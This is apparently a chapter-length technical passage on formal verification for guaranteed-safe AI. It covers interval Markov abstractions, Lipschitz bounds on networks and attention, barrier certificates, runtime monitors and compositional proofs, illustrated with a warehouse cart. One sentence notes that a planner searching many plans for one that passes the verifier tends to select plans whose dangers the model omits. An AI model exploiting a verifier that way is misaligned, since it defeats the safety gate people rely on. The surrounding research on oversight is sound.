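The same idea turns a continuous system with random noise into a finite table. Suppose a cart starts braking somewhere in the first metre of an aisle and stops 0.3 to 1.3 metres further on, with every distance in that range equally likely. If it starts braking at $x$, it crosses a line at the 1-metre mark with probability $x + 0.3$, up to a maximum of 1. If the table treats the whole first metre as one cell, it lists this probability as a range from 0.3 to 1. Two half-metre cells would have ranges of 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1. Smaller cells narrow the ranges but make the table longer. The survey *Data-Driven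 Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls this kind of table an interval Markov decision process, and a verifier can solve it with the interval calculations described earlier.

This calculation requires the braking law. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, build such a table from observations of a system whose equations are unknown:

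1. Divide the space into a grid of cells, and add states for everything outside it. Noise can often carry a system off any grid, so the table would be unsound without them.
2. For each cell and action, collect observed transitions that start in that cell.
3. For each observation, work out where the system could have ended up from any other point in the cell, given the same noise. This requires a known limit on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 1 and a cart went from 0.4 to 1.3 metres, a cart starting elsewhere in the first metre would have stopped between 0.7 and 1.9 metres.
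4. For each destination, count how many of these ranges lie entirely inside it and how many touch it. The range from 0.7 to 1.9 touches both the first and the second metre but lies inside neither.
5. Convert the counts into lower and upper limits on the probability, with a margin for the limited data.

In the experiments, all the limits hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. If they do, any lower bound on success computed from the table also holds for the real system.

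To save memory, Nazeri and colleagues keep a separate table for each coordinate of the destination and multiply the probabilities. For a robot with two position and two velocity coordinates, a grid of 30 cells per dimension has 810,000 cells. A single joint table would take about 80 gigabytes, while the separate tables take 3.4 gigabytes. With 25,000 observations for each cell-action pair, the method certified that the robot would reach its goal with probability at least 0.868. If every pair has its own observations, the method needs about 180 billion transitions, which is feasible only in simulation.

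Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the noise is independent across coordinates. A wet floor could break this assumption by disturbing the cart's position and speed together.

Limited data also make it hard to prove that a rare event is rare enough. The method can never set the upper limit on an unobserved transition's probability to zero. In the smallest experiment, a mass on a track with 2,601 cells, a transition that never appears in 25,000 observations still gets an upper limit of about 0.0008 per step, calculated from the method's formula. Over ten steps, that could add up to 0.8%, far above a ceiling of 0.1%. A verifier could do better with physical knowledge, such as a top speed that rules out the transition.

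### Learned abstractions with a measured error

Most cells in a grid capture distinctions that don't matter. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, instead train a neural network to choose the simplification. This network, the encoder, turns each state of the environment into a short string of bits, and a second network learns the probabilities of moving between strings. The encoder copies the facts used in the specification, such as "unsafe", directly into reserved bits, so it cannot merge a safe state with an unsafe one. For LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with six continuous coordinates and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground, the learned model has 16,384 states, while a grid that divides each continuous coordinate into 100 intervals would have $4 \times 10^{12}$.

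The learned model comes with an error bound. Let $L_P$ be the average distance between the real probabilities of the next bit string and the model's probabilities, and let $L_R$ be the average error in the predicted reward. Both averages are over the states the agent visits when it follows its policy. Then the average gap in behaviour between a real state and its simplified version satisfies

$$\text{average gap} \;\le\; \frac{L_R + \gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

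The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later events less weight. Delgrange and colleagues estimate upper bounds on $L_R$ and $L_P$ from samples, with a stated confidence, without needing the environment's equations.

The bound is far too loose to be useful at the measured errors. Across five standard control tasks, $L_P$ ranged from 0.13 for LunarLander to 0.65 for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the $L_P$ term alone gives LunarLander a bound of 13, although two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A bound of 0.01 would require an $L_P$ of about 0.0001. The verifier computed a discounted failure probability of 0.07 for LunarLander, but that figure describes the learned model, and the bound is too loose to show how close it is to the failure probability in the original simulation.

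Discounting also makes a safety gate underweight later failures. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash certain to happen at step 500 counts as a failure probability of only 0.7%.

The average also hides errors in rarely visited states. Delgrange and colleagues give a second bound that covers any two real states with the same bit string, but it grows in inverse proportion to how often the agent visits them. If the agent is in each state once in 10,000 steps, the bound is 20,000 times as large as the average one. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the agent has least experience, such as on a shortcut that the delivery robot has rarely used and where it has never met a forklift.

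Later work improves the training more than it tightens the bound. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy and its simplified model together, one room of a grid world at a time. Observed success rates were close to the model's predictions, so learned models may be much more accurate than the bounds guarantee. A new policy can also take the agent into states where its model is poor. *Deep SPI* (2025) addresses this by keeping each new policy close to the previous one, and proves that performance then improves steadily. This guarantee covers only reward, so a policy can improve steadily while remaining unsafe.

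Engineers have long used reduced-order models, which describe a system such as an air flow with a handful of numbers. According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), the classical linear versions had an error bound that engineers could calculate before using the model. The paper finds no accepted way to provide the same kind of bound for each query to a neural model of dynamics.

### From the model to the world

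Every guarantee so far relates one model to another, or to a system that meets stated assumptions. The braking study had the same limit, because no theorem connected its simulated camera to a real one.

The simplest attempt to bridge the gap is Dalrymple and colleagues' correction for model error, $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which gives 0.905 for $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $n = 1{,}000$ steps. The errors need not be independent, but the correction assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most $\epsilon$, whatever happened before. If $\epsilon$ limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, adding up the chances still leaves at least a 0.9 chance of no error.

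The harder assumption is that somebody knows $\epsilon$. A chance of nearly 10% that the model fails would far exceed a ceiling of one in a thousand, so a gate with that ceiling would need an $\epsilon$ of about one in a million. If the model specifies which outcomes are possible, any other outcome is a clear violation. About 3 million steps without a violation would then support such an $\epsilon$ with 95% confidence, as long as conditions stay the same. But the AI's own choices can change them. A planner that searches through many plans for one that passes the verifier will tend to select plans whose dangers are missing from the model.

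The formula also treats errors as occasional events, but a wrong number in the table is wrong every time it is used. To account for this, we can let $\epsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between a row of the table and the real probabilities. If the real chance of going from near to collision is 0.12 instead of 0.1, then $\epsilon$ is 0.02. Over three steps, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.9 percentage points on the increase in risk. The actual risk rises only from 0.00396 to 0.00475, so the bound can be far above the actual increase even when the formula's assumptions hold.

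Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that these problems cannot be fixed in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and models of physical systems are approximations, so we can expect at most a guarantee about a rough approximation over a short time. In Dickson's example, engineers formally checked the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software for certain faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that building a world model doesn't solve the safety problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the threats directly.

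Nora Ammann answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. A proof may need only the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Ammann also repeats the argument of Dalrymple and colleagues that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, which a world model makes explicit. People who rely on tests, for example, assume that the situations they tested resemble the ones the system will meet.

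Making assumptions explicit makes it easier to find the false one when a prediction fails. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a system learns the rules of simple puzzle-like environments and proves statements about them in the proof checker Lean. Since Lean rules out faulty reasoning, a false prediction must come from a false rule, and the system can find that rule and explore further. But these environments give immediate feedback and have no randomness. A gate has to prevent the first serious accident, so it may be too late to find the false assumption afterwards.

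Some assumptions can become part of the specification. For proofs based on the laws of physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification also require the system to stay where those laws are known to be accurate. The specification for a warehouse cart could similarly require the cart to stay on floors where someone has tested its brakes. This works for conditions that the cart controls, but not for others, such as how fast people walk.

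For conditions outside the system's control, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a cautious backup controller when they disagree. The verifier then has to show only that the backup could still recover, perhaps just two steps ahead. Hatfield-Dodds replies in a comment that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but that seems wrong for a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks the conditions. Short horizons do not help by themselves, since five hundred guarantees of two steps each, with the same $\epsilon$ of $10^{-4}$, still come to 0.905 over 1,000 steps. The monitor improves on this only if it detects an error while the cart can still stop, and it may not when someone steps out from behind a shelf.

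The dispute is about whether sound models of important systems can be tight enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that they can "risible", and another commenter asks how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. Dickson's argument shows that the word "guaranteed" needs a condition, but the same argument applies to bridges and aircraft, and engineers still find calculations about them worthwhile. The question about psychology is harder to answer because, although a limit on walking speed is easy to state and check, nobody has proposed a comparable limit on what a persuasive text can lead a person to do.

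### Which states would a neural sampler have?

Designers can give a neural world model a bounded state space by choosing inputs with bounded ranges. In the braking study, the car's distance and speed and the sun's altitude all had stated ranges. A network that samples whole theories can also help if each theory is a finite table that a verifier can check separately.

Bengio and colleagues' predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements in natural language, has no fixed list of states. Someone could ask it about an unlimited number of statements, and no rule determines which of them together describe a complete situation. "Every reachable state" therefore has no meaning for it until someone supplies a list of states. Limiting input length would make the number of possible inputs finite, but still far too large to check one by one.

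Someone could choose 20 statements, such as "the floor is wet" and "a person is within 2 metres", and treat each combination of true and false as a state. That gives about a million states, few enough for a model checker, and the predictor could fill in the transition probabilities. The table would have the same fault as the 0.275 for the cart and the pallet, because each combination covers many situations and the predictor outputs an average over them. A sound table needs the worst case within each combination, which the predictor does not provide.

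## Smoothness and guarantees over many steps

A verifier can bound the worst case in a region without checking every point, given a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Suppose a world model gives a collision risk of 0.0004 at one position in an aisle, and the risk never changes by more than 0.002 per metre. Then the risk cannot exceed 0.001 anywhere within 0.3 metres of that position. If the risk is no higher at the other positions checked, 84 evenly spaced checks cover a 50-metre aisle. If the risk could change by 0.2 per metre, the same aisle would need more than 8,000 checks.

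The limit on the rate of change is the Lipschitz constant. For a function $f$, it is the smallest $L$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert \le L\, \lVert x - y \rVert.$$

The same idea works for a classifier that gives each class a score and picks the highest. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the top score leads the next by $m$, the answer cannot change for any input within a distance of $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. The verifier runs the network once and needs no search. This proves that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network mistakes a person for a pallet, it will make the same mistake for every image within that distance.

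### How errors grow

The Lipschitz constant also determines how far a prediction can drift over many steps. Let $f$ be the real motion of the cart and $g$ the model's version, and suppose the model is wrong by at most $e$ per step at every state the real cart visits. If the real cart is at $x$ and the predicted cart is at $y$, the distance between them after the next step is

$$\lVert f(x) - g(y) \rVert \le \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert + \lVert g(x) - g(y) \rVert \le e + L\,\lVert x - y \rVert,$$

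where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model. Each step multiplies the old error by at most $L$ and adds at most $e$. Starting from no error, the total after $t$ steps is at most

$$e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1}) = e\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With an error of 1 centimetre per step, the limits after 50 steps are very different:

| Lipschitz constant | Largest possible error after 50 steps |
|---|---|
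| 0.9 | 0.0995 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m |
| 1.1 | 11.6 m |

With a constant of 0.9, the error never reaches 0.1 metres, however long the cart runs. With a constant of 1.1, a more accurate model helps surprisingly little. If the proof can tolerate an error of half a metre, a model accurate to 1 centimetre per step stays within that limit for 18 steps, and one accurate to 1 millimetre per step stays within it for 41. This is why ARIA prefers applications that are not too sensitive to initial conditions. All these figures are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel.

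Sometimes a different measure of distance brings the constant below 1. Suppose a cart has a position error $p$ and a speed error $s$, and each step changes them to $0.5p + 2s$ and $0.5s$. In ordinary distance, one step can more than double the error. If the verifier counts speed errors ten times as heavily, the constant falls to at most 0.7, so the errors must shrink toward zero over many steps. This measure is called a contraction metric, and ARIA includes contraction metrics among the certificates it wants its proof language to support.

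### Bounding a network's constant

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. A layer of weighted sums stretches distances by at most a factor of its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU never stretches them. If one layer at most doubles a distance and the next at most triples it, the two together stretch it by at most a factor of six.

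The product is often too large because the layers rarely stretch the same direction. The earlier network $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$, whose constant is 1, but its two layers each have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2. The constant would be 2 only if a change in $x$ could raise both terms at once, but only one term responds to $x$ at a time. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) analysed an idealised case in which the layers' most stretched directions are random. There the product overestimates the constant by a factor of at least about 3 for each activation layer, or about 100 for a network with five layers of weights.

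Semidefinite programmes give tighter bounds. These are optimisation problems in which a matrix of unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The best-known version, LipSDP, uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, and it gives a bound of exactly 1 for the absolute-value network. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, report that LipSDP scales poorly to the deep, wide networks used in practice. They derive formulas that avoid solving the programme, and the resulting bounds fall between those of LipSDP and the simple product in both tightness and the computation they require.

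Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no efficient method can be exact for every network unless P equals NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that for three layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within any given factor. A verifier can always compute a sound upper bound, but it may have no practical way to determine how many times larger the bound is than the true value.

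Designers can avoid this problem by building the network from layers that never stretch distances. One method is to penalise large weights during training, but this only keeps the constant roughly under control. Another is to use a formula that produces valid weights whatever values training chooses. A third is to change the training algorithm so that every update leaves the weights valid. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third method in *LipNeXt* to train an image classifier with 2 billion parameters and a constant of 1. It classified 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with well over 80% for unconstrained classifiers, and 41.2% were both correct and provably stable. The certified changes are also tiny. If spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, they would alter each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255.

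### Why attention has no global constant

LipNeXt contains no attention, the operation that already makes transformers compute-intensive to verify by bound propagation. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention, which scores pairs of tokens by multiplying their vectors, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

An example with three tokens, each a single number, shows why. Let the numbers be $x$, $r$ and $-r$, and let the score between two tokens be their product. The output for the first token is an average of all three numbers, weighted by the softmax of its scores $x^2$, $xr$ and $-xr$. At $x = 0$ the scores are equal, so the output is the plain average, 0. If $x$ rises slightly, weight shifts from $-r$ to $r$. A larger $r$ makes the weights shift faster and makes each shift change the output more. At $x = 0$, the output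 changes at a rate of $(2r^2 + 1)/3$, which is 67 for $r = 10$ and 6,667 for $r = 100$. Since $r$ can be arbitrarily large, no single constant bounds this rate for every input.

Self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the token vectors have limited length, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that this constant then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. Layer normalisation limits the length of the vectors entering attention, but it can greatly stretch differences between its own inputs, because the standard deviation it divides by can be close to zero. Implementations usually add a small number, such as 0.00001, to the variance, which limits the stretching to a factor of about 316 per layer. Over 24 layers, these factors alone multiply to about $10^{60}$.

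Kim and colleagues propose replacing the product of two vectors with their negative squared distance. If the weights are also restricted, this version has a finite constant for inputs of any size, although the bound still grows with the length of the text.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models whose Lipschitz constants stay below a known limit. They removed layer normalisation, limited the size of the weights after every training step and rescaled the attention scores. Residual connections normally add a layer's input to its output, which can double distances even if the layer itself never stretches them, so 24 layers could multiply a distance by about 17 million. To avoid this, Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average.

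They tested models with 145 million parameters on internet text, measuring how often each predicted the next token correctly:

| Model | Bound on the constant | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Loosely constrained | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Most loosely constrained | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

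A Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ is useless to a verifier. It guarantees that two outputs differ by less than 0.01 only if the inputs differ by less than $10^{-266}$, which is far below the precision of the network's arithmetic. Newhouse and colleagues combined the layers' bounds in the simple way, and the largest value inside the network in a test was only 160. The true constant is therefore probably much smaller, but a verifier can use only a bound it can prove.

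Results were better on an easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text, where a model with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 outperformed a standard baseline. Newhouse and colleagues warn, however, that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified to withstand input changes as large as convolutional networks can.

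### Barrier functions and supermartingales

When a verifier moves a set of states forward step by step, its approximation errors build up. A barrier function avoids this by reducing a claim about many steps to a condition on one. It assigns a number $B(x)$ to each state $x$, such that:

- $B$ is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every harmful state.
- From any state that is not harmful, the expected value of $B$ after one step is at most $B(x) + c$.

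The probability of harm within $T$ steps, starting from $x_0$, is then at most $B(x_0) + cT$.

To prove this, let $X_t$ be the state after $t$ steps, and track $M_t = B(X_t) + c\,(T - t)$ until harm occurs or time runs out. At each step, the first term rises by at most $c$ on average and the second falls by $c$, so $M_t$ does not grow on average, which makes it a supermartingale. If harm occurs, $M_t$ is at least 1 at that moment. By Ville's inequality, which also gave the lower limit on the true theory's posterior, the chance that $M_t$ ever reaches 1 is at most $M_0 = B(x_0) + cT$.

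For the cart, we can assign 0 to clear, 0.1 to near and 1 to collision. The expected values after one step are

$$\text{from clear: } 0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002, \qquad \text{from near: } 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1.$$

On average, the value rises by 0.002 from clear and does not rise from near, so $c = 0.002$. The chance of a collision within three steps is then at most $0 + 3 \times 0.002 = 0.006$, and the exact chance is 0.00396. The bound is higher because it adds 0.002 for each of the three steps, although a cart that first comes near someone on the third step has no time left to hit them. Over 100 steps, the bound is 0.2 and the exact value is about 0.18. At 500 steps, the bound reaches 1 and gives no information, while the exact value is about 0.63.

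The method also works with credal sets, as long as the condition holds for every distribution in the set. In the earlier intervals, the chance of coming near is at most 0.04 and the chance of then colliding is at most 0.2, so we can assign the value 0.2 to near. The value then rises by at most $0.04 \times 0.2 = 0.008$ per step, which gives a bound of 0.024 over three steps. The interval calculation gave 0.01568, so with a ceiling of 0.02 the gate would open under that calculation but not under this barrier function.

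If $c$ is zero, the bound doesn't depend on time. The certificates that Chatterjee and colleagues added to Storm are of this kind, and each is a finite table with one number per state. A barrier function can instead be a formula that covers infinitely many states.

Suppose a cart follows a line on the floor. At each step, its sideways deviation changes from $x$ metres to $0.9x + w$, where $w$ is a random disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Harm means straying a metre or more from the line. With $B(x) = x^2$, the expected value after one step is $0.81x^2 + 0.0025$, so it rises by at most $c = 0.0025$ per step. A cart that starts on the line therefore has a chance of at most $50 \times 0.0025 = 0.125$ of straying that far within 50 steps. The proof covers every possible deviation without using a grid.

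If the disturbance follows a normal distribution, a better function gives a much tighter bound. The expected value of $B(x) = e^{38(x^2-1)}$ grows by a factor of exactly $1/0.9$ per step, so $0.9^t B(x)$ is a supermartingale, and the chance of harm within 50 steps is at most $e^{-38}/0.9^{50}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. Unlike the first bound, which needed only the disturbance's mean and variance, this one depends on the shape of the distribution. It may be false if large disturbances are more common than the normal distribution predicts.

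### Neural networks as certificates

For complicated systems, researchers may not know which formula to try for $B$, so they train a neural network to use as $B$. A verifier then tests the conditions everywhere, and researchers add any point where they fail to the training data. As with any certificate, only the final test has to be trusted. ARIA wants its proof language to support a related certificate, the reach-avoid supermartingale, which Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues used in 2023 to train controllers for random systems. This certificate shows that a system will probably reach its goal without first entering a harmful state.

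The final test is where the Lipschitz constant comes in. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of 0.01 at every point of a grid, and the quantity being tested has a constant of 10. Each point then covers everything within 0.001 of it in every coordinate, so a grid needs 500 points per unit of length. At a million points per second, the time needed depends enormously on the number of dimensions:

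| Dimensions | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.25 seconds |
| 4 | $6 \times 10^{10}$ | 17 hours |
| 6 | $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ | 500 years |

For a random system, the verifier must also bound an average over the noise at every point.

Better methods use fewer points. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds, which cover a whole cell at once. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also bounds how fast the slope changes. Within a cell, the error of a straight-line approximation shrinks with the square of the cell's width, so the cells can be much larger. The method learned and verified certificates of stability for six simulated systems, using branch and bound on graphics processors. The disturbances in these systems have a known maximum size, which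 makes them easier to handle than unbounded random noise. Even so, according to the paper, the computation required grows rapidly with the number of dimensions, and very large systems are "a fundamental challenge".

A certificate also gives a monitor a specific condition to check. For the cart, the condition at clear holds only if at most 2% of steps from clear lead to near. If the warehouse's records show 5%, the certificate has failed, and the operators can learn this before anyone is hurt.

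### Smooth probabilities and jumping samples

Designers can give a neural posterior sampler a small Lipschitz constant, with some loss of accuracy, but its samples will still change abruptly. Suppose a small change in a sensor reading lowers the probability that the sampler's next word is "clear" from 0.70 to 0.69. If the sampler uses the same random numbers for both readings, about one run in a hundred will produce a different word, and everything after it may differ too. No limit on the network's Lipschitz constant can prevent this, because the output can't change gradually from one word to another.

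A verifier can accept these jumps if it needs only the probability of harm. Softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities smoothly. If no score changes by more than $\eta$, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most $\eta/2$, so the probability of any set of words changes by at most that much. For a text of $n$ tokens, suppose the distributions for the next token differ by at most $d$ after every possible beginning. Then the probability that the whole text has any given property changes by at most

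$$1 - (1-d)^n \le nd.$$

This bound grows linearly with the length of the text, not exponentially, because it treats two texts as entirely different from the first word where they differ onward. The condition must still hold after every prefix, including those the sampler almost never produces.

The guarantee is not very useful for comparing sentences. To keep the change below 0.001 over 100 tokens, $d$ must be at most 0.00001, so no score may move by more than 0.00002. If the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 10, the inputs must be within 0.000002 of each other. Two different sentences are almost never that close once a network has turned them into vectors, so checking one sentence usually covers no others. The guarantee is more useful for sensor readings that vary continuously.

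The sampling method also affects smoothness. If the sampler always takes the most probable word, a tiny change in the scores can move that word's probability from 1 to 0. Keeping only the few most probable words can cause similar jumps. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1, to make the output less random, multiplies their largest possible change by ten.

Physical outcomes follow the same pattern. In the earlier example of a cart that stops 0.3 to 1.3 metres after it starts braking, the chance of crossing the line rises by only 0.01 for each centimetre the cart travels before braking. If the cart always took 0.8 metres to stop, the chance would jump from 0 to 1 at a single braking position. Noise can therefore make the probability of harm smooth even when each run either crosses the line or doesn't.

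Randomised smoothing, which Brau and colleagues describe, deliberately adds such noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes a majority vote. This works for any network, including a transformer, but the guarantee is only probabilistic because the verifier estimates the vote from samples. Averaging a risk estimate over nearby positions in the same way could also hide a small dangerous spot.

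Too much smoothness would cause errors in Bengio's predictor, because a single word can rightly change the posterior a great deal. Suppose the probability of a collision should be 0.01 given "the brakes were fine" and 0.99 given "the brakes were not fine". If the vectors for these two sentences are 0.5 apart and the predictor's Lipschitz constant is 1, its two answers can differ by at most 0.5, so at least one must be wrong by 0.24 or more.

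A barrier function requires a bound on the expected value of $B$ after the next step, but it doesn't require a smooth network. The verifier can compute that value exactly from a finite table, but can only estimate it from a sampler, and the samples may miss a rare jump to a harmful state. If $B$ is 0 in the current state and 1 in a collision, showing that its expected value rises by at most one in a million again takes about 3 million collision-free draws for every state the verifier checks.

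## Building a proof from parts

Even twenty carts with three states each have about 3.5 billion joint states, so engineers verify large systems piece by piece. This requires a model made of components that a verifier can analyse separately, each with a declared interface that lists everything it exchanges with the rest. The verifier also needs a proved rule that turns facts about the components into a fact about the whole. ARIA's planned language offers several ways to combine models, but combining two models does not by itself combine the proofs about them.

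### Adding up risks

The simplest such rule is the union bound. For any events $A_1, \dots, A_n$,

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n) \le P(A_1) + \dots + P(A_n).$$

Each cart has a 0.00396 chance of a collision within three steps, so the chance that any of 20 carts collides is at most $20 \times 0.00396 = 0.0792$. This sum can't be too small, because it double-counts runs in which two carts collide. If the carts move independently, the exact chance is $1 - (1 - 0.00396)^{20} \approx 0.0763$. Both calculations use only the three-state table, not the joint state space.

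Assuming independence makes little difference here because the risks are small. But with 253 carts, the union bound exceeds 1 and is useless, while independent carts would have a 63% chance of at least one collision.

Whether failures are independent matters much more when a proof relies on backups. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that detects objects with several sensors. If two sensors each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in $n^2$ cases. A camera and a laser scanner that each miss a person once in 1,000 times would then both miss the person once in a million times. But if both fail mainly in fog, they may fail together almost once in 1,000 times. A verifier can add risks without knowing how they are related, but it can multiply them only if it knows the failures are independent.

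The sum for the 20 carts still depends on each cart's figure of 0.00396 being correct when the other 19 are around. If one cart parks where it hides pedestrians from another, the second cart's table and the total are both wrong.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with components that affect one another. The verifier proves that each component meets a guarantee as long as its surroundings meet an assumption, then shows that the other components satisfy the assumption. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

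1. The sender's message collides with another message with probability below 0.1.
2. If that probability is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
3. If the channel does so, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

The whole system therefore delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. The second premise has to hold for every sender that keeps collisions below 0.1. To check it, the verifier searches for a behaviour of the channel that satisfies the assumption but breaks the guarantee. This search involves only the channel, so nobody has to build the combined model.

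Circular assumptions can make such a proof worthless. Suppose cart A stays out of a crossing as long as cart B does, and cart B stays out as long as cart A does. Both statements are true even if both carts drive in and collide. Mertens and colleagues prove a circular rule that avoids this problem because one of its premises needs no assumption. For example, a proof about a cart and an automatic door might start from the fact that the door always stays open for at least five seconds, whatever the cart does. It follows that the cart never stops in the doorway, and therefore that the door never closes on it.

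The rules also work for credal sets, provided the sets are convex and the distribution chosen from a set is allowed to depend on everything that has happened so far. They don't carry over directly when an unknown quantity, such as the quality of a brake, stays fixed. For that case, Mertens and colleagues offer a second version, which treats the quantity as a parameter with one value throughout the system. If raising the parameter never makes any component safer, a verifier can use this version to show that raising it never makes the whole system safer, and then needs to check only the highest value.

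A common shortcut for combining probability intervals can invalidate a proof built from parts. Suppose two independent carts each come near a person with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. The probability that both do is between 0.01 and 0.04, and the probability that only the first does is between 0.08 and 0.18. If the combined model keeps only these intervals, it allows probabilities of 0.04 for both, 0.08 for each cart alone and 0.8 for neither. Each cart would then come near a person with probability 0.12, but both would do so almost three times as often as independent carts would. The combined model therefore allows behaviours that its components cannot produce, so a guarantee proved from the components may not hold for it.

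Someone also has to find the assumptions. Engineers often know what one component expects of another, but automating the search is difficult. According to *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012), some earlier methods that learned assumptions automatically might never finish.

### Solving a model zone by zone

When a system moves through its parts one after another, a program can solve each part and combine the answers without anyone supplying assumptions. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) does this for Markov decision processes. A string diagram shows the parts as boxes and the routes between them as wires, which may form loops.

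Suppose a cart enters a packing zone, where it collides with probability 0.01 and otherwise moves on to a loading zone. There it finishes its job with probability 0.8, returns to packing with probability 0.19 and collides with probability 0.01. The probability $c$ of ever colliding satisfies

$$c = 0.01 + 0.99\,(0.01 + 0.19\,c),$$

which gives $c \approx 0.0245$. Each zone might have thousands of internal states, but once the verifier has solved it, only the probabilities of leaving by each exit matter. If the warehouse has fifty identical aisles, the verifier solves one and reuses the result.

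Choices complicate this, because the most dangerous action inside a zone may depend on what lies beyond each exit. Watanabe and colleagues therefore keep the results of every policy that could matter, along with the probability of reaching each exit. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024), a follow-up, uses Pareto curves, which describe the best available trade-offs.

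The 2023 program solved models with 100 million positions in 6 to 130 seconds, and splitting the models into parts made it faster. The speedup depended on how finely the researchers divided them. The method covers a cart that moves from zone to zone but not 20 carts that move at once. Watanabe and colleagues believe parallel systems like this would require much more information about each part.

### Components without a specification

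All these rules need a specification of what each component does, but some components have none. Seshia and colleagues raised this problem for perception networks. A braking controller can be specified precisely, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

One response is to specify the interface instead. Zheng and colleagues want a perception component to declare which kinds of object it reports, in what units and coordinates, for what period, and with what uncertainty. It should also be able to report "unknown". A contract lists the conditions the component needs, such as good lighting, and the properties its output should have. They stress that such a contract is not itself a guarantee. Suppose it states that the camera detects anyone within five metres with probability at least 0.99 in each frame. The verifier can use that number, but the evidence for it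 comes from tests. The verifier also can't conclude that the camera misses someone three frames in a row at most once in a million times, because whatever hides a person in one frame will probably hide them in the next.

The emergency-braking study used the computed set of each component's outputs in place of a contract. This works only while the networks are small enough for their outputs to be bounded.

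### What a causal graph adds

A causal graph divides a model by cause and effect. Each variable has a few parents, which directly influence it, and a mechanism that gives its probability for each setting of the parents. The joint distribution is the product of these local pieces:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

An engineer can test the mechanism for braking distance separately and replace it when the cart gets new tyres. The other mechanisms stay the same unless the change affects them. For example, if people start walking closer to the cart because it stops faster, the mechanism for how people move needs updating too.

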